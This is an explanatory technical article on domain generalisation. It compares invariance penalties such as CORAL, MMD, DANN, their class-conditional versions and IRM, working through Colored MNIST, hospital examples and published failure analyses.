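# Invariance Penalties for Domain Generalisation, and Why None Is Best on Every Dataset

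## The problem: training on several domains to predict in a new one

Machine learning models commonly work on data from their training sources but fail on data from a new source, such as another hospital, camera, country or year. Domain generalisation is the area of machine learning that addresses this problem. The usual approach is to train on labelled data from several sources and use the differences between them to infer what is likely to hold in a new one. Many methods do this by adding an invariance penalty to the training loss, which grows when a chosen quantity differs between training sources. Methods differ in the quantity they choose, and no choice has performed best on every dataset.

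A common illustration of the problem comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019), in which a neural network learns to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so the rule "green means cow, beige means camel" gives a low training error. The network then misclassifies a cow on a sandy beach.

Real systems do this too. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave pictures of cows to a commercial image tagger. It returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence for a cow in an Alpine pasture, but for a cow on a beach it returned "water" and "seashore" and not "cow". They then measured the effect with images from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. Their classifier learned 15 animal classes from ten locations in the American Southwest. It mislabelled 19%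 of images from those locations and 41% from nine new locations in the same region. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at the original ones. The background is evidently not the only cause, since lighting, viewpoint and camera type also change with location.

### Domains, and what the learner may see

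A domain, written E and called an "environment" in many papers, is one source of data with its own joint distribution of input X and label Y. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021) defines the problem as learning from labelled examples in several training domains, each with a different distribution, to predict in a test domain whose distribution differs from all of them. The classes are the same in every domain. In PACS, a common image benchmark, the training domains can be sketches, cartoons and paintings, with photographs as the test domain.

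Domain adaptation is a related but easier problem, because the learner also has unlabelled inputs from the test domain. *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf, 2013) illustrates the practical difference with blood samples. A machine measures the cells in a patient's sample, and an expert marks each cell as a lymphocyte or not. Each patient is a domain. A domain-adaptation method has to run again for every new patient, while a domain-generalisation method trains only once.

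*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) states that a learner with no data from the test domain must assume that some statistical regularity holds in both the training domains and the test domain. Methods differ in which regularity they assume.

They also disagree about what counts as success. Muandet and colleagues treat domains as random draws from a distribution over domains, so the natural aim is a low average error on new domains. Arjovsky and colleagues want a low error in the worst domain of a large set that includes domains quite unlike the training ones. If beaches are rare, a cow detector that fails on beaches can still have a low average error, but its worst-case error will be high.

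### Ordinary training and spurious attributes

The baseline for everything that follows is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is ordinary training on the pooled data. Let ℓ(f(x), y) be the loss of a predictor f on one example, and let the risk in domain e be the expected loss there:

Rₑ(f) = E[ ℓ(f(X), Y) | E = e ]

With K training domains of equal size, ERM minimises (1/K) Σₑ Rₑ(f) over f, using sample averages in place of the expectations.

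ERM uses any correlation that lowers this average, and some of those correlations involve spurious attributes. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) calls an attribute A spurious if it affects the input without causing the label, such as the background of a photograph or the hospital that took an X-ray. Such an attribute can still predict the label very well within the training data, often better than anything related to the label's real causes.

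Pooling also hides the evidence that could reveal a spurious correlation. Suppose 80% of the cow pictures from one country show green pasture and 90% of those from another do. The link between cows and green is strong in both countries, but its strength differs, which is a reason to distrust it. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that shuffling the two sets together, a routine step in preparing data, destroys this information.

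### Two older ideas

The thought that a stable relation is a trustworthy one comes from causal statistics. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from the fact that the distribution of Y given all its direct causes stays the same when someone interferes with any variable other than Y. In the linear case they assume

Y = μ + X·γ + ε

where γ is non-zero only for a certain subset of the inputs, and the noise ε is independent of that subset and has the same distribution in every domain. Their method, invariant causal prediction, considers the possible subsets of inputs, keeps each one for which a statistical test finds no change between domains, and reports only the variables common to all the survivors. One of their cases comes from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of a certain gene varied clearly more in the knockout data than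 in the ordinary data, but once they conditioned on the activity of a second gene, they could no longer detect a difference. The second gene is therefore a plausible cause.

This method does not carry over directly to images, because a single pixel is hardly a cause of anything and the number of subsets doubles with every added input. Arjovsky and colleagues kept the principle but replaced the search over subsets with a learned set of features.

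A separate line of work began with the inputs. Muandet and colleagues used a kernel method to represent each domain's input distribution as a point μₑ in a high-dimensional space. They measured how much the domains differ by the average squared distance of these points from their centre μ̄, (1/K) Σₑ ‖μₑ − μ̄‖². For a suitable kernel, this is zero only if all the distributions are the same. Their algorithm searches for a transformation of the inputs that makes this average small while preserving their information about the label. They assumed that P(Y | X) is the same in every domain or changes smoothly with P(X). In the worked example at the end of this section, P(Y | X) differs between domains, so the first version of this assumption fails.

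### The common form of the methods

Most current methods split the predictor in two, f = w∘φ. The representation φ turns an input into features, and the classifier w turns the features into a prediction. In a neural network w is typically the last layer and φ is everything before it. The training objective then has the form

L(φ, w) = (1/K) Σₑ Rₑ(w∘φ) + λ · Ω(φ, w)

The first term is the average loss over the training domains. Ω is the invariance penalty, and λ is the penalty weight. Setting λ = 0 gives ERM, and a very large λ makes the penalty close to a hard constraint. In *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021) derive an objective of the same form, prediction error plus λ times a regulariser, by asking how a representation can limit the change in P(Y | φ) between training and test data.

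Neither term is enough alone. A representation that maps every image to the same number has the same distribution in every domain, so it satisfies many penalties perfectly but is useless for prediction. The loss term rules it out, provided λ is not too large. But the right size for λ depends on the units of the penalty, so it has no natural scale. *Fishr* (2021), a paper on a later penalty, lists a value of about 91,257 for the best-known experiment in this field, found by a random search over 50 trials.

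*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) starts from the same average over K domains and argues that each added domain puts one more condition on the features, so the set of features that meet every condition can only shrink. Features that are useful in only some domains may be lost.

### Three things a penalty can hold constant

Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Generalization*, list three distributions of the raw input X and label Y that can be compared across domains: the marginal P(X), the class-conditional P(X | Y) and the posterior P(Y | X). Replacing X with the features φ(X) and requiring one of these distributions to be the same in every domain gives the three kinds of invariance. The sign ⟂ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given".

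Marginal invariance requires the features to have the same distribution in every domain, whatever the labels:

φ(X) ⟂ E

Class-conditional invariance requires this within each class separately, so that the features of cows match across domains and so do the features of camels:

φ(X) ⟂ E | Y

Predictor invariance requires a given feature value to mean the same thing everywhere, so that the label has the same distribution given the features:

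Y ⟂ E | φ(X)

Kaur and colleagues classify MMD, DANN and CORAL as aiming at marginal invariance, C-MMD and CDANN at class-conditional invariance, and IRM and VREx at predictor invariance. Federici and colleagues call the same three conditions independence, separation and sufficiency, names taken from research on fair classification. A method can fall under more than one condition, and Federici and colleagues place VREx under both sufficiency and independence.

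A method also never enforces the full independence statement. It penalises some statistic that a computer can estimate from a batch of examples, such as a difference in means or covariances, and that statistic can be zero while the distributions still differ. For predictor invariance the usual target is already a weaker one, equal conditional means. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, write it as

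E[Y | φ(X) = z, E = e₁] = E[Y | φ(X) = z, E = e₂]

for every feature value z that occurs in both domains. With a two-valued label, the mean fixes the whole distribution. The condition is silent about feature values that only one domain contains.

The three conditions can conflict. Suppose a feature is positive in 75% of sick patients and 25% of healthy ones in every hospital, so class-conditional invariance holds. In hospital A, half the patients are sick, so half of all patients are positive, and a positive patient has a 75% chance of being sick. In hospital B, 90% of patients are sick, so 70% of all patients are positive, and a positive patient has about a 96% chance (0.675/0.70) of being sick. Marginal invariance and predictor invariance both fail because the proportion of sick patients differs between the hospitals.

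The result reverses if we exchange the roles of feature and label. Suppose a positive feature means a 75% chance of sickness at every hospital, but the hospitals differ in how often the feature is positive. By the same arithmetic, predictor invariance holds and class-conditional invariance fails. The conflict mostly disappears when class frequencies are equal in all domains, because class-conditional invariance then implies the other two kinds by Bayes' rule.

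### Colored MNIST

Much of the argument about these penalties refers to one synthetic dataset, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The construction has three steps:

1. Give each image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 25%. The result is the final label Y.
3. Colour the image red or green so that the colour agrees with Y (red for 1, green for 0) in 90% of cases in one training domain, 80% in the other, and 10% in the test domain.

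Because of the flips in the second step, a model that reads every digit perfectly and ignores colour is right 75% of the time in every domain. That is the best accuracy possible without colour, and guessing gives 50%. A model that reversed the link between colour and label seen in training could score 90% on the test domain, but the training data contain no evidence that the link will reverse.

ERM relies on colour because, over the two training domains together, colour agrees with the label in 85% of cases and shape in only 75%. When the two disagree, colour matches the label about 65% of the time, so the best predictor for the pooled data follows colour on every image. Kamath and colleagues reduce the problem to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and confirm that the ERM solution is wrong on 90% of test cases. Its squared-error loss in the test domain is 0.985, compared with 0.5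 for always predicting zero, halfway between the labels −1 and +1, and 0.375 for the best predictor that uses shape alone.

Arjovsky and colleagues trained a small neural network on actual images using ERM and measured 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test domain. The training accuracy exceeds the 85% achievable from colour alone, presumably because the network also memorised some images. The same network trained on greyscale copies reached 73.0% in the test domain, close to the ceiling.

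The dataset also shows how the three invariances differ. The percentages in the table are calculated as if the two classes were equally frequent, which is nearly true of MNIST. Each is given for the two training domains first, then for the test domain.

| Invariance | What it compares | Colour (red) | Shape (digit 5 to 9) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal | Share of all images with the feature | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |
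| Class-conditional | Share with the feature among images with label 1 | 90, 80, 10 | 75, 75, 75 |
| Predictor | Share with label 1 among images with the feature | 90, 80, 10 | 75, 75, 75 |

Class-conditional and predictor invariance both reject colour and accept shape, whereas marginal invariance accepts either feature on its own. A representation that contains both features differs slightly between the training domains, because colour and shape match in 70% of images in one domain and 65% in the other. Discarding either feature removes this difference, but discarding shape reduces training accuracy less, so a marginal penalty can push the model towards colour, the wrong feature.

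Federici and colleagues optimised each condition directly on this dataset and found that the class-conditional and predictor versions lowered the test error. Arjovsky and colleagues caution that the class-conditional version works here because the digit shapes and label frequencies happen to be the same in every domain, and that it would fail if the mix of digits changed.

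## Penalties that match feature distributions across domains

Marginal invariance, φ(X) ⟂ E, is the simplest of the three conditions to turn into a penalty, because it does not involve the labels. Researchers developed three common penalties for it, CORAL, MMD and DANN, for domain adaptation, where they bring the features of a labelled training domain closer to those of an unlabelled test domain. In domain generalisation, the same penalties compare the training domains with one another, in the hope that features with the same distribution in all of them will keep it in a new domain. The methods differ in how they measure the gap between two distributions, which determines which differences they miss.

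### CORAL: covariances

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, turned it into a penalty for neural networks. With d features, a domain's covariance matrix C has d rows and d columns, and the penalty for two domains is

Ω_CORAL = ‖C₁ − C₂‖²_F / (4d²)

where ‖·‖²_F is the sum of the squares of all the entries. In each training step, the same network computes features for a batch of n examples from each domain. Subtracting every feature's batch average gives an n × d matrix Z, and ZᵀZ/(n − 1) is the batch covariance. With more than two training domains, the penalty is an average over pairs.

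Take two features with these covariance matrices, where a semicolon separates the rows:

C₁ = [1, 0.5; 0.5, 1]

C₂ = [3, −0.5; −0.5, 1]

The difference C₁ − C₂ is [−2, 1; 1, 0], and its squared entries add up to 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6. Since d = 2, the penalty is 6/16 = 0.375. Two thirds of the penalty comes from the first feature's larger variance in the second domain, and one third from the change in how the two features move together.

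The penalty depends on the scale of the features. Halving every feature divides the covariances by 4 and the penalty by 16, to about 0.023. The final classifier can undo the change by doubling its weights, so the penalty can fall without any change in the predictions. Sun and Saenko rely on the classification loss to keep the features from shrinking to a single point, and they set λ so that the two losses were about equal at the end of training. In one of their adaptation experiments with photographs of office objects, they also trained with λ = 0, and the domains moved apart until the covariance distance was at least 100 times its size under the penalty.

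*Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges that CORAL captures only second-order statistics. The formula above ignores differences in the features' averages, but the version that Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) tested in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* compares those too.

Even if the penalty also compares averages, it can be zero for very different distributions. Suppose a network computes one feature from a medical scan. In hospital A, half the patients are ill, and the feature is 1 for the ill and −1 for the healthy. In hospital B, 90% are ill, and the feature is 1/3 for the ill and −3 for the healthy. The feature has average 0 and variance 1 in both hospitals, so the CORAL penalty is zero even though the hospitals share no feature values.

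### MMD: kernel means

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such differences. It builds on the idea that Muandet and colleagues used, of representing each distribution as a point μ in a high-dimensional space, and it is the distance between two such points. A kernel k(z, z′), which measures the similarity of two feature vectors, makes it possible to compute this distance without ever writing down the points:

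MMD² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² = E[k(z₁, z₁′)] + E[k(z₂, z₂′)] − 2 E[k(z₁, z₂)]

Here z₁ and z₁′ are independent draws from the first domain, and z₂ and z₂′ from the second. On a minibatch, the first two terms are the average similarities within each domain, and the last is twice the average similarity between domains. For a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2σ²), the result is zero only if the distributions are identical.

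With σ = 1, the average similarity is 0.568 within hospital A, 0.821 within hospital B and 0.552 between them, so MMD² is about 0.28, where CORAL gave zero. With σ = 10, MMD² falls to about 0.000003, which would be too small to distinguish from random variation between batches. The guarantee that only identical distributions give zero is therefore of little practical use if the kernel is too wide or too narrow for the features.

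Long, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*, respond to this by combining several kernels and applying the penalty to several layers of the network. They also reduce its cost. Comparing every pair of examples takes time proportional to the square of the sample size, so they divide the data into groups of four, with two examples from each domain, and average

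k(z₁, z₁′) + k(z₂, z₂′) − k(z₁, z₂′) − k(z₁′, z₂)

over the groups. The time is then proportional to the sample size.

Sun and Saenko note that minimising CORAL's difference in covariances is similar to minimising MMD with a polynomial kernel. With a linear kernel, MMD compares only the averages. *Domain Generalization with Adversarial Feature Learning* (2018) brought MMD to domain generalisation, using it to align several training domains inside an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input.

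### DANN: a domain classifier

The domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) replaces the fixed formula with a second classifier that learns to tell the domains apart. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, took the idea from a theoretical measure of distance. Given a set H of two-valued classifiers η, the H-divergence between two distributions is

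d_H = 2 · max over η in H of | P₁(η = 1) − P₂(η = 1) |

One can estimate it by training a classifier to predict which domain an example comes from. If the classifier's error rate is ε on equal numbers of examples from each domain, the estimate is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier does no better than guessing and 2 when it is always right.

In DANN, the domain classifier D acts on the features φ(X), and the full objective is

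min over φ and w, max over D:  (1/K) Σₑ Rₑ(w∘φ) − λ · L_D(D∘φ)

where L_D is the average loss of the domain classifier. A training step on one minibatch goes as follows:

1. The representation φ computes features for examples from all the training domains.
2. The label classifier w predicts each example's class from these features, and D predicts its domain.
3. Both classifiers change their weights to reduce their own loss.
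4. The representation changes its weights to reduce the label loss and *increase* the domain loss.

Ganin and colleagues carry out the last step with a gradient reversal layer between φ and D, which passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back. Standard training software can then update all three parts at once. In their toy problem, the training data are two crescent-shaped classes, and the test data are the same shapes rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network misclassified part of the rotated data, while DANN, which was given the rotated points without their labels, classified both sets perfectly.

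DANN can remove only the differences that its domain classifier detects. The best classifier with a single threshold on the hospital feature assigns values above 2/3 to hospital A. It correctly classifies half the patients from A and all those from B, so its error rate is 25% and the estimated divergence is 1. A classifier with three thresholds makes no errors, so the estimate is 2. Ganin and colleagues therefore require the domain classifier to be at least as flexible as the label classifier. A more flexible domain classifier gives a stricter penalty, but it must also adapt to features that change at every step.

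### When class proportions differ

A stricter penalty can make predictions worse. In the same two hospitals, half the patients in A are ill and 90% of those in B. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both, any classifier that uses them predicts illness for the same share p of patients in each hospital. Its error rate is at least |p − 0.5| in A and at least |0.9 − p| in B. These add up to at least 0.4 for every p, so the average error across the two hospitals is at least 20%, even if the original scans show perfectly who is ill. Features that predict the label without error must have different distributions in the two hospitals, so the penalty conflicts with the prediction loss.

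Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a general result of this kind for two-valued labels. They use the Jensen–Shannon distance d_JS, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no values in common. Let Y₁ and Y₂ stand for the label distributions in the two domains, Z₁ and Z₂ for the feature distributions, and ε₁ and ε₂ for the error rates. If d_JS(Y₁, Y₂) is at least as large as d_JS(Z₁, Z₂), then

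ε₁ + ε₂ ≥ ½ · [ d_JS(Y₁, Y₂) − d_JS(Z₁, Z₂) ]²

The distance between the two domains' label distributions cannot exceed the length of a path that runs from the true labels in domain 1 to the predictions there, then to the predictions in domain 2, and then to the true labels in domain 2. The middle part of this path is at most d_JS(Z₁, Z₂), because applying a classifier to two feature distributions cannot make them easier to tell apart. The first and last parts are at most √ε₁ and √ε₂. Rearranging and squaring gives the bound.

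For proportions of 50/50 and 90/10, d_JS(Y₁, Y₂) is about 0.383. If the features are perfectly aligned, the theorem implies that the two error rates add up to at least 0.073, a much weaker bound than the 0.4 from the direct argument. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not necessarily the tightest. It is useful mainly because it holds for any method of aligning features. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes from the bound that combining invariant features with a low training error is "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ.

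This conclusion needs some qualification for domain generalisation. In adaptation, the test domain has no labels, so the forced errors can all fall there without affecting the training loss. If hospitals A and B are both training domains, the errors raise the training loss, and a moderate λ aligns the features only partly. A crude penalty can also do less harm than an exact one. The hospital feature in the CORAL example predicts illness perfectly with a threshold at zero, and CORAL does not penalise it. However, the penalty is zero because the feature is scaled differently in each hospital, and nothing ensures that the threshold would work in a third.

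Zhao and colleagues also looked for the effect in practice by training DANN to transfer between three digit datasets with different class frequencies. In all four transfers they plotted, accuracy on the target data rose within ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source data kept improving. The datasets differ in more than class frequencies, so this decline alone does not establish the cause. They report similar curves for datasets they had deliberately unbalanced, which makes their explanation more plausible.

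### Support and invertibility

Alignment can fail even when class proportions are equal. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, inputs in the first domain are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 in the upper half. In the second they are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 in the lower half. The rule "predict 1 between −0.5 and 1.5" is perfect in both. A representation that adds 1 to the inputs of the first domain and subtracts 1 from those of the second makes both feature distributions uniform between 0 and 1. But the labels are then reversed between the domains, so every classifier's error rates on the two add up to exactly 1. The theorem gives a lower bound of 0 here, because the label distributions are the same. If both domains have labels, the mistake shows up in the training loss, but not if the second is the test domain.

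Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, made two related objections at about the same time. One is that the representation can discard information needed to keep the relationship between features and labels stable. Suppose that in every hospital, all patients with scan pattern a are ill and none with pattern b are, and that φ gives both patterns the same feature value. Where the patterns are equally common, a patient with this value has a 50% chance of illness. Where 90% of these patients have pattern a, the chance is 90%. P(Y | φ) therefore varies between hospitals even though P(Y | X) does not. In general, stability carries over from the inputs to the features only if φ is invertible, meaning that the input can be recovered from the features. But an invertible φ cannot make the training data cover more of the test data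 than before, which was the reason for changing the representation.

Nobody can measure this loss without labels from the test domain. According to *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020), the benefit of invariance has to exceed the loss of adaptability, which is impossible to guarantee in practice.

Their other objection is that the distributions do not need to be equal. If P(Y | X) is stable, the training data only need to cover every region where test data occur, meaning that the support of the training distribution contains that of the test distribution. The frequencies can differ. Johansson and colleagues tested this with ordinary MNIST digits as the training domain and the same kind of digits, with some classes removed, as the test domain. The training data covered the test data, so ordinary training should have sufficed. DANN performed steadily worse as they removed more classes. When the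 test images had photographs as backgrounds, DANN helped while few classes were missing, but did no better than training without it once enough were removed.

They then kept DANN's features fixed and fitted a new final classifier with test-domain labels. This classifier was almost as accurate as a model trained fully on labelled test data. So the features still contained information about the digits, and the errors arose because the original classifier did not fit the test domain's features.

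As an alternative, Johansson and colleagues derived a bound on the test error with three terms:

- the training error, reweighted towards the test distribution;
- a measure of how much of the test data lies where training data are scarce;
- the effect of discarded information, which is unobservable.

The middle term can be zero even when the two distributions differ, so it does not force a model to match class proportions. But a domain-generalisation method has no inputs from the test domain, so it cannot compute this term either.

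### The class-conditional versions

A penalty for class-conditional invariance avoids the class-proportion problem by using the training domains' labels to compare feature distributions across domains within each class. A feature that is 1 for everyone who is ill and −1 for everyone who is healthy then has a penalty of zero, whatever proportion of each domain is ill.

Li, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representations*, justify this choice by the direction of cause and effect. If the inputs cause the label, P(Y | X) can remain stable when P(X) changes. If the label causes the inputs, as a person's identity determines what a photograph of their face looks like, a change in viewpoint normally changes both. For K domains they penalise

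(1/K) Σ_y Σₑ ‖μₑ,ᵧ − μ̄ᵧ‖²

where μₑ,ᵧ is the kernel mean of class y in domain e and μ̄ᵧ is the average of these means over the domains. This is the idea behind C-MMD, which computes MMD separately for each class. Because a class with few examples gives a noisy estimate, they add a second term that compares whole domains after giving every class equal weight. In hospital B, the ill patients would count for half of the total instead of 90%.

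CDANN, which Li, Tian and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Deep Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Adversarial Networks*, does the same with domain classifiers. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) describes it as having a label classifier, one domain classifier for each class, and one more domain classifier for the features with equalised class weights, which makes twelve classifiers for ten classes. Both methods need every class to appear in every domain's batch, which is difficult when there are many classes or some are rare.

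A simpler remedy is to resample each training domain so that all classes are equally frequent, and then use a marginal penalty. Shui, Wang and Gagné (2021), in *On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization*, consider such resampling practical. But it equalises class proportions only across the training domains, and the test domain's proportions remain unknown.

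The class-conditional penalties have the same limitation. They make P(φ | Y) equal across domains, but the joint distribution of features and labels in the test domain then matches that of the pooled training data only if the class proportions also match. Their inventors expect little damage when the features predict the label well, because the proportions then have little influence on P(Y | φ).

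A stronger assumption is that the features that determine the label have the same distribution within each class in every domain. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2020) shows that this assumption is necessary. In its counterexample, a hidden quantity c determines the label, which is 1 when c is at least 0. The model observes x₁ = c + α and x₂ = α, where α is a constant that differs between domains.

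| Domain | α | c when the label is 1 | c when the label is 0 | x₁ when the label is 1 | x₁ when the label is 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Training 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 | −3 to −1 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Test | 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |

All the ranges are uniform distributions. Within each class, x₁ has the same distribution in both training domains, so it incurs no class-conditional penalty, and a threshold at 1.5 classifies all the training data correctly. In the test domain, the same threshold correctly classifies only a quarter of the examples with label 1, and overall accuracy is 62.5%. The feature x₁ − x₂ recovers c and gives correct predictions in every domain, but it incurs a penalty because the distribution of c within each class differs between the training domains. Within-class distributions can also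 differ between domains in real data. For example, the shapes of a given handwritten digit may vary from one group of writers to another.

Meeting the assumption is not always enough. Mahajan and colleagues also used a synthetic dataset with two features. One has a simple linear relation to the label that is exact in the first training domain, slightly noisy in the second and useless in the test domain. The other has a more complicated relation that is equally reliable in every domain. On the test domain, ERM reached 57.6% accuracy, C-MMD 58.9% and CDANN 55.9%, while the marginal versions, MMD and DANN, reached 62.9% and 53.0%. Standard deviations over ten runs were up to about 7 points, so most of these differences are too small to mean much.

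Mahajan and colleagues conjecture that the network learns the linear feature first because it is simple, and keeps it because small shifts in its values are enough to satisfy the penalty. A method that was told which feature was reliable, and matched examples with the same value of that feature, reached 77.8%. This result shows what the right constraint could achieve, but it is not a fair comparison with methods that weren't given that information.

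Shui and colleagues approach the problem from the side of theory. With every class given equal weight, they show that

test error ≤ average training error + κ + α·δ

Here κ is the largest remaining mismatch between the class-conditional feature distributions of the training domains, and δ is the distance, in the raw inputs, from the test domain to the nearest training domain. The factor α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how sensitive the representation is to differences between inputs. A class-conditional penalty reduces κ but does not change δ, so Shui and colleagues add a term to the loss that makes φ smoother. The bound is weak for ordinary networks, because α equals 1 for any deterministic representation that is not constant, and δ will be close to 1 for domains as different as sketches and photographs. It still shows that matching the training domains perfectly does not by itself guarantee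 good performance on the test domain. Kaur and colleagues proved that neither the marginal nor the class-conditional constraint is right for every kind of shift, so there is no general reason to prefer one.

### Separating the causes of failure

A poor test score alone is not enough to tell which of these problems caused it. To find out, Galstyan and colleagues split a model's error on an unseen domain into four parts. They keep the trained features fixed and fit new linear classifiers to them, using labels from the unseen domain that were not available when the model was trained. Each row of the table adds one more restriction, and the extra error from that restriction is the row's share of the total.

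| Part of the error | What they measure |
| --- | --- |
| Training underfitting | The model's error on the training domains |
| Test inseparability | Extra error on the unseen domain, with the best linear classifier for that domain alone |
| Misalignment | Extra error when one linear classifier has to serve the training and unseen domains together |
| Classifier non-invariance | Extra error with the classifier that the model actually learned |

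They measure invariance in a similar way, by how much more accurate a linear domain classifier is than guessing. They measure it among the training domains, then with the unseen domain included, and then within each class. They chose two datasets with the same class proportions in every domain, so that differences in these proportions would not affect the analysis.

The first was a modified Colored MNIST with five domains, each pairing every digit class with its own random colour. All the methods, including ERM, produced features that a classifier could not assign to the right training domain. Features from the unseen domain were still easy to distinguish from those of the training domains, and the error there was usually above 80%. The classes were still separable within each domain, so the error came from misalignment and from the final classifier. Increasing λ cannot fix this, because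 the features already match across the training domains.

One method, which uses a kernel measure of the dependence between features and domain, did succeed. At a penalty weight near 1, its features became invariant in the unseen domain as well, and its test error was 9%, the same as its training error. At larger weights, the features began to collapse and the training error rose.

The second dataset, Camelyon17, consists of 450,000 small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours. The features were about as invariant on the unseen hospital as on the training hospitals, but invariance did not correlate with the error. For the models that performed well, the largest part of the error was test inseparability, meaning that even a linear classifier fitted to data from the new hospital could not separate tumour from normal tissue well. This part became large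 and erratic only once the domains were hard to tell apart, which happened after a few epochs even under ERM.

Galstyan and colleagues suspected that training was damaging the features, so they froze a network pretrained on general photographs and trained only a linear classifier on its features. Error on the test hospital fell from 28.7% to 7.7%, and to 7.0% without weight decay, a standard term that keeps the weights small. The best classifier they could fit to the training and test hospitals together had an error of 6.2%, so little of the remaining error came from the choice of classifier.

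The frozen network had a different architecture and had seen far more varied images than the network trained from scratch, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of invariance. Galstyan and colleagues say that the causal link between invariance and poor features is unclear, and they had only two unseen hospitals to examine. Still, the frozen features differed clearly between hospitals and gave a much more accurate classifier, so matching the feature distributions was not necessary for good performance on this dataset.

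## Invariant risk minimisation: from the constraint to a trainable penalty

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) does not ask the features to have the same distribution in every domain. It asks for features on which one and the same classifier is the best choice in every domain. Arjovsky and colleagues state this as a constrained problem:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘φ) over φ and w,

subject to: in every training domain e, no other classifier w̄ gives a lower loss Rₑ(w̄∘φ) than w does

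With squared error or cross-entropy loss, the best prediction for a feature value depends only on the average label among examples with that value. The constraint therefore amounts to the weaker form of predictor invariance, equal conditional means across environments.

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with a regression problem that has two inputs, a cause of the label and an effect of it:

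X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The variance σ² is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. Least-squares regression in each domain gives these coefficients:

| Inputs used | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ only | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on X₁ alone is the same in both domains. Its mean squared error in training is 10 in one domain and 20 in the other, while a regression on both inputs gets below 1. But a new domain may break the link between Y and X₂. If something there sets X₂ to a million, any predictor that gives X₂ a substantial weight will be very inaccurate.

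The older methods fail on this problem. The variance of X₁ differs between domains, so a marginal penalty would discourage the model from using the one input that gives a stable prediction. Invariant causal prediction requires the prediction errors to have the same distribution in every domain, but here the error variance doubles.

### Deriving IRMv1

The constraint is hard to use because it contains further optimisation problems. Checking a single φ requires finding the best classifier in each domain and comparing these classifiers, all of which change whenever φ changes. Training a neural network changes φ thousands of times. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the constraint with a penalty that can be calculated from one batch of data.

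They start with a linear classifier and squared error, where the best classifier in domain e has a formula, with expectations taken in that domain:

wₑ = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[φY]

The obvious penalty, the squared distance ‖w − wₑ‖², can move gradient descent away from the right answer. In the regression problem, let φ(X) = (X₁, c·X₂) and w = (1, 0), where c controls how much of the spurious input gets through and the right answer is c = 0. In the domain with σ² = 10, the best classifier gives the second feature a weight of 0.909/c. The penalty rises from about 1.7 at c = 1 to about 8,300 at c = 0.01, then drops to zero at c = 0, so gradient descent would move c away from 0.

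Multiplying through by the matrix removes the inverse:

‖E[φφᵀ]w − E[φY]‖²

This is zero exactly when w is optimal. In the example it equals 100c² in one domain and 400c² in the other. Both are smooth and smallest at c = 0.

The penalty still has a loophole, similar to the one in CORAL. Multiplying φ by a small number γ and dividing w by γ leaves every prediction unchanged but multiplies the penalty by γ². Fixing w closes the loophole, and φ can still absorb any change of scale. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that w can be a single number, fixed at 1, so that the representation outputs the prediction itself.

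The expression inside the penalty is half the gradient of the squared error with respect to w, so the same idea carries over to other losses. The result is IRMv1:

minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(φ) + λ·gₑ² ] over φ, where gₑ is the derivative of Rₑ(w·φ) with respect to w at w = 1

Training never changes w. The derivative gₑ shows whether the loss in domain e would fall if all the model's outputs were scaled slightly up or down. For a classifier, this indicates whether it is overconfident or underconfident overall in that domain.

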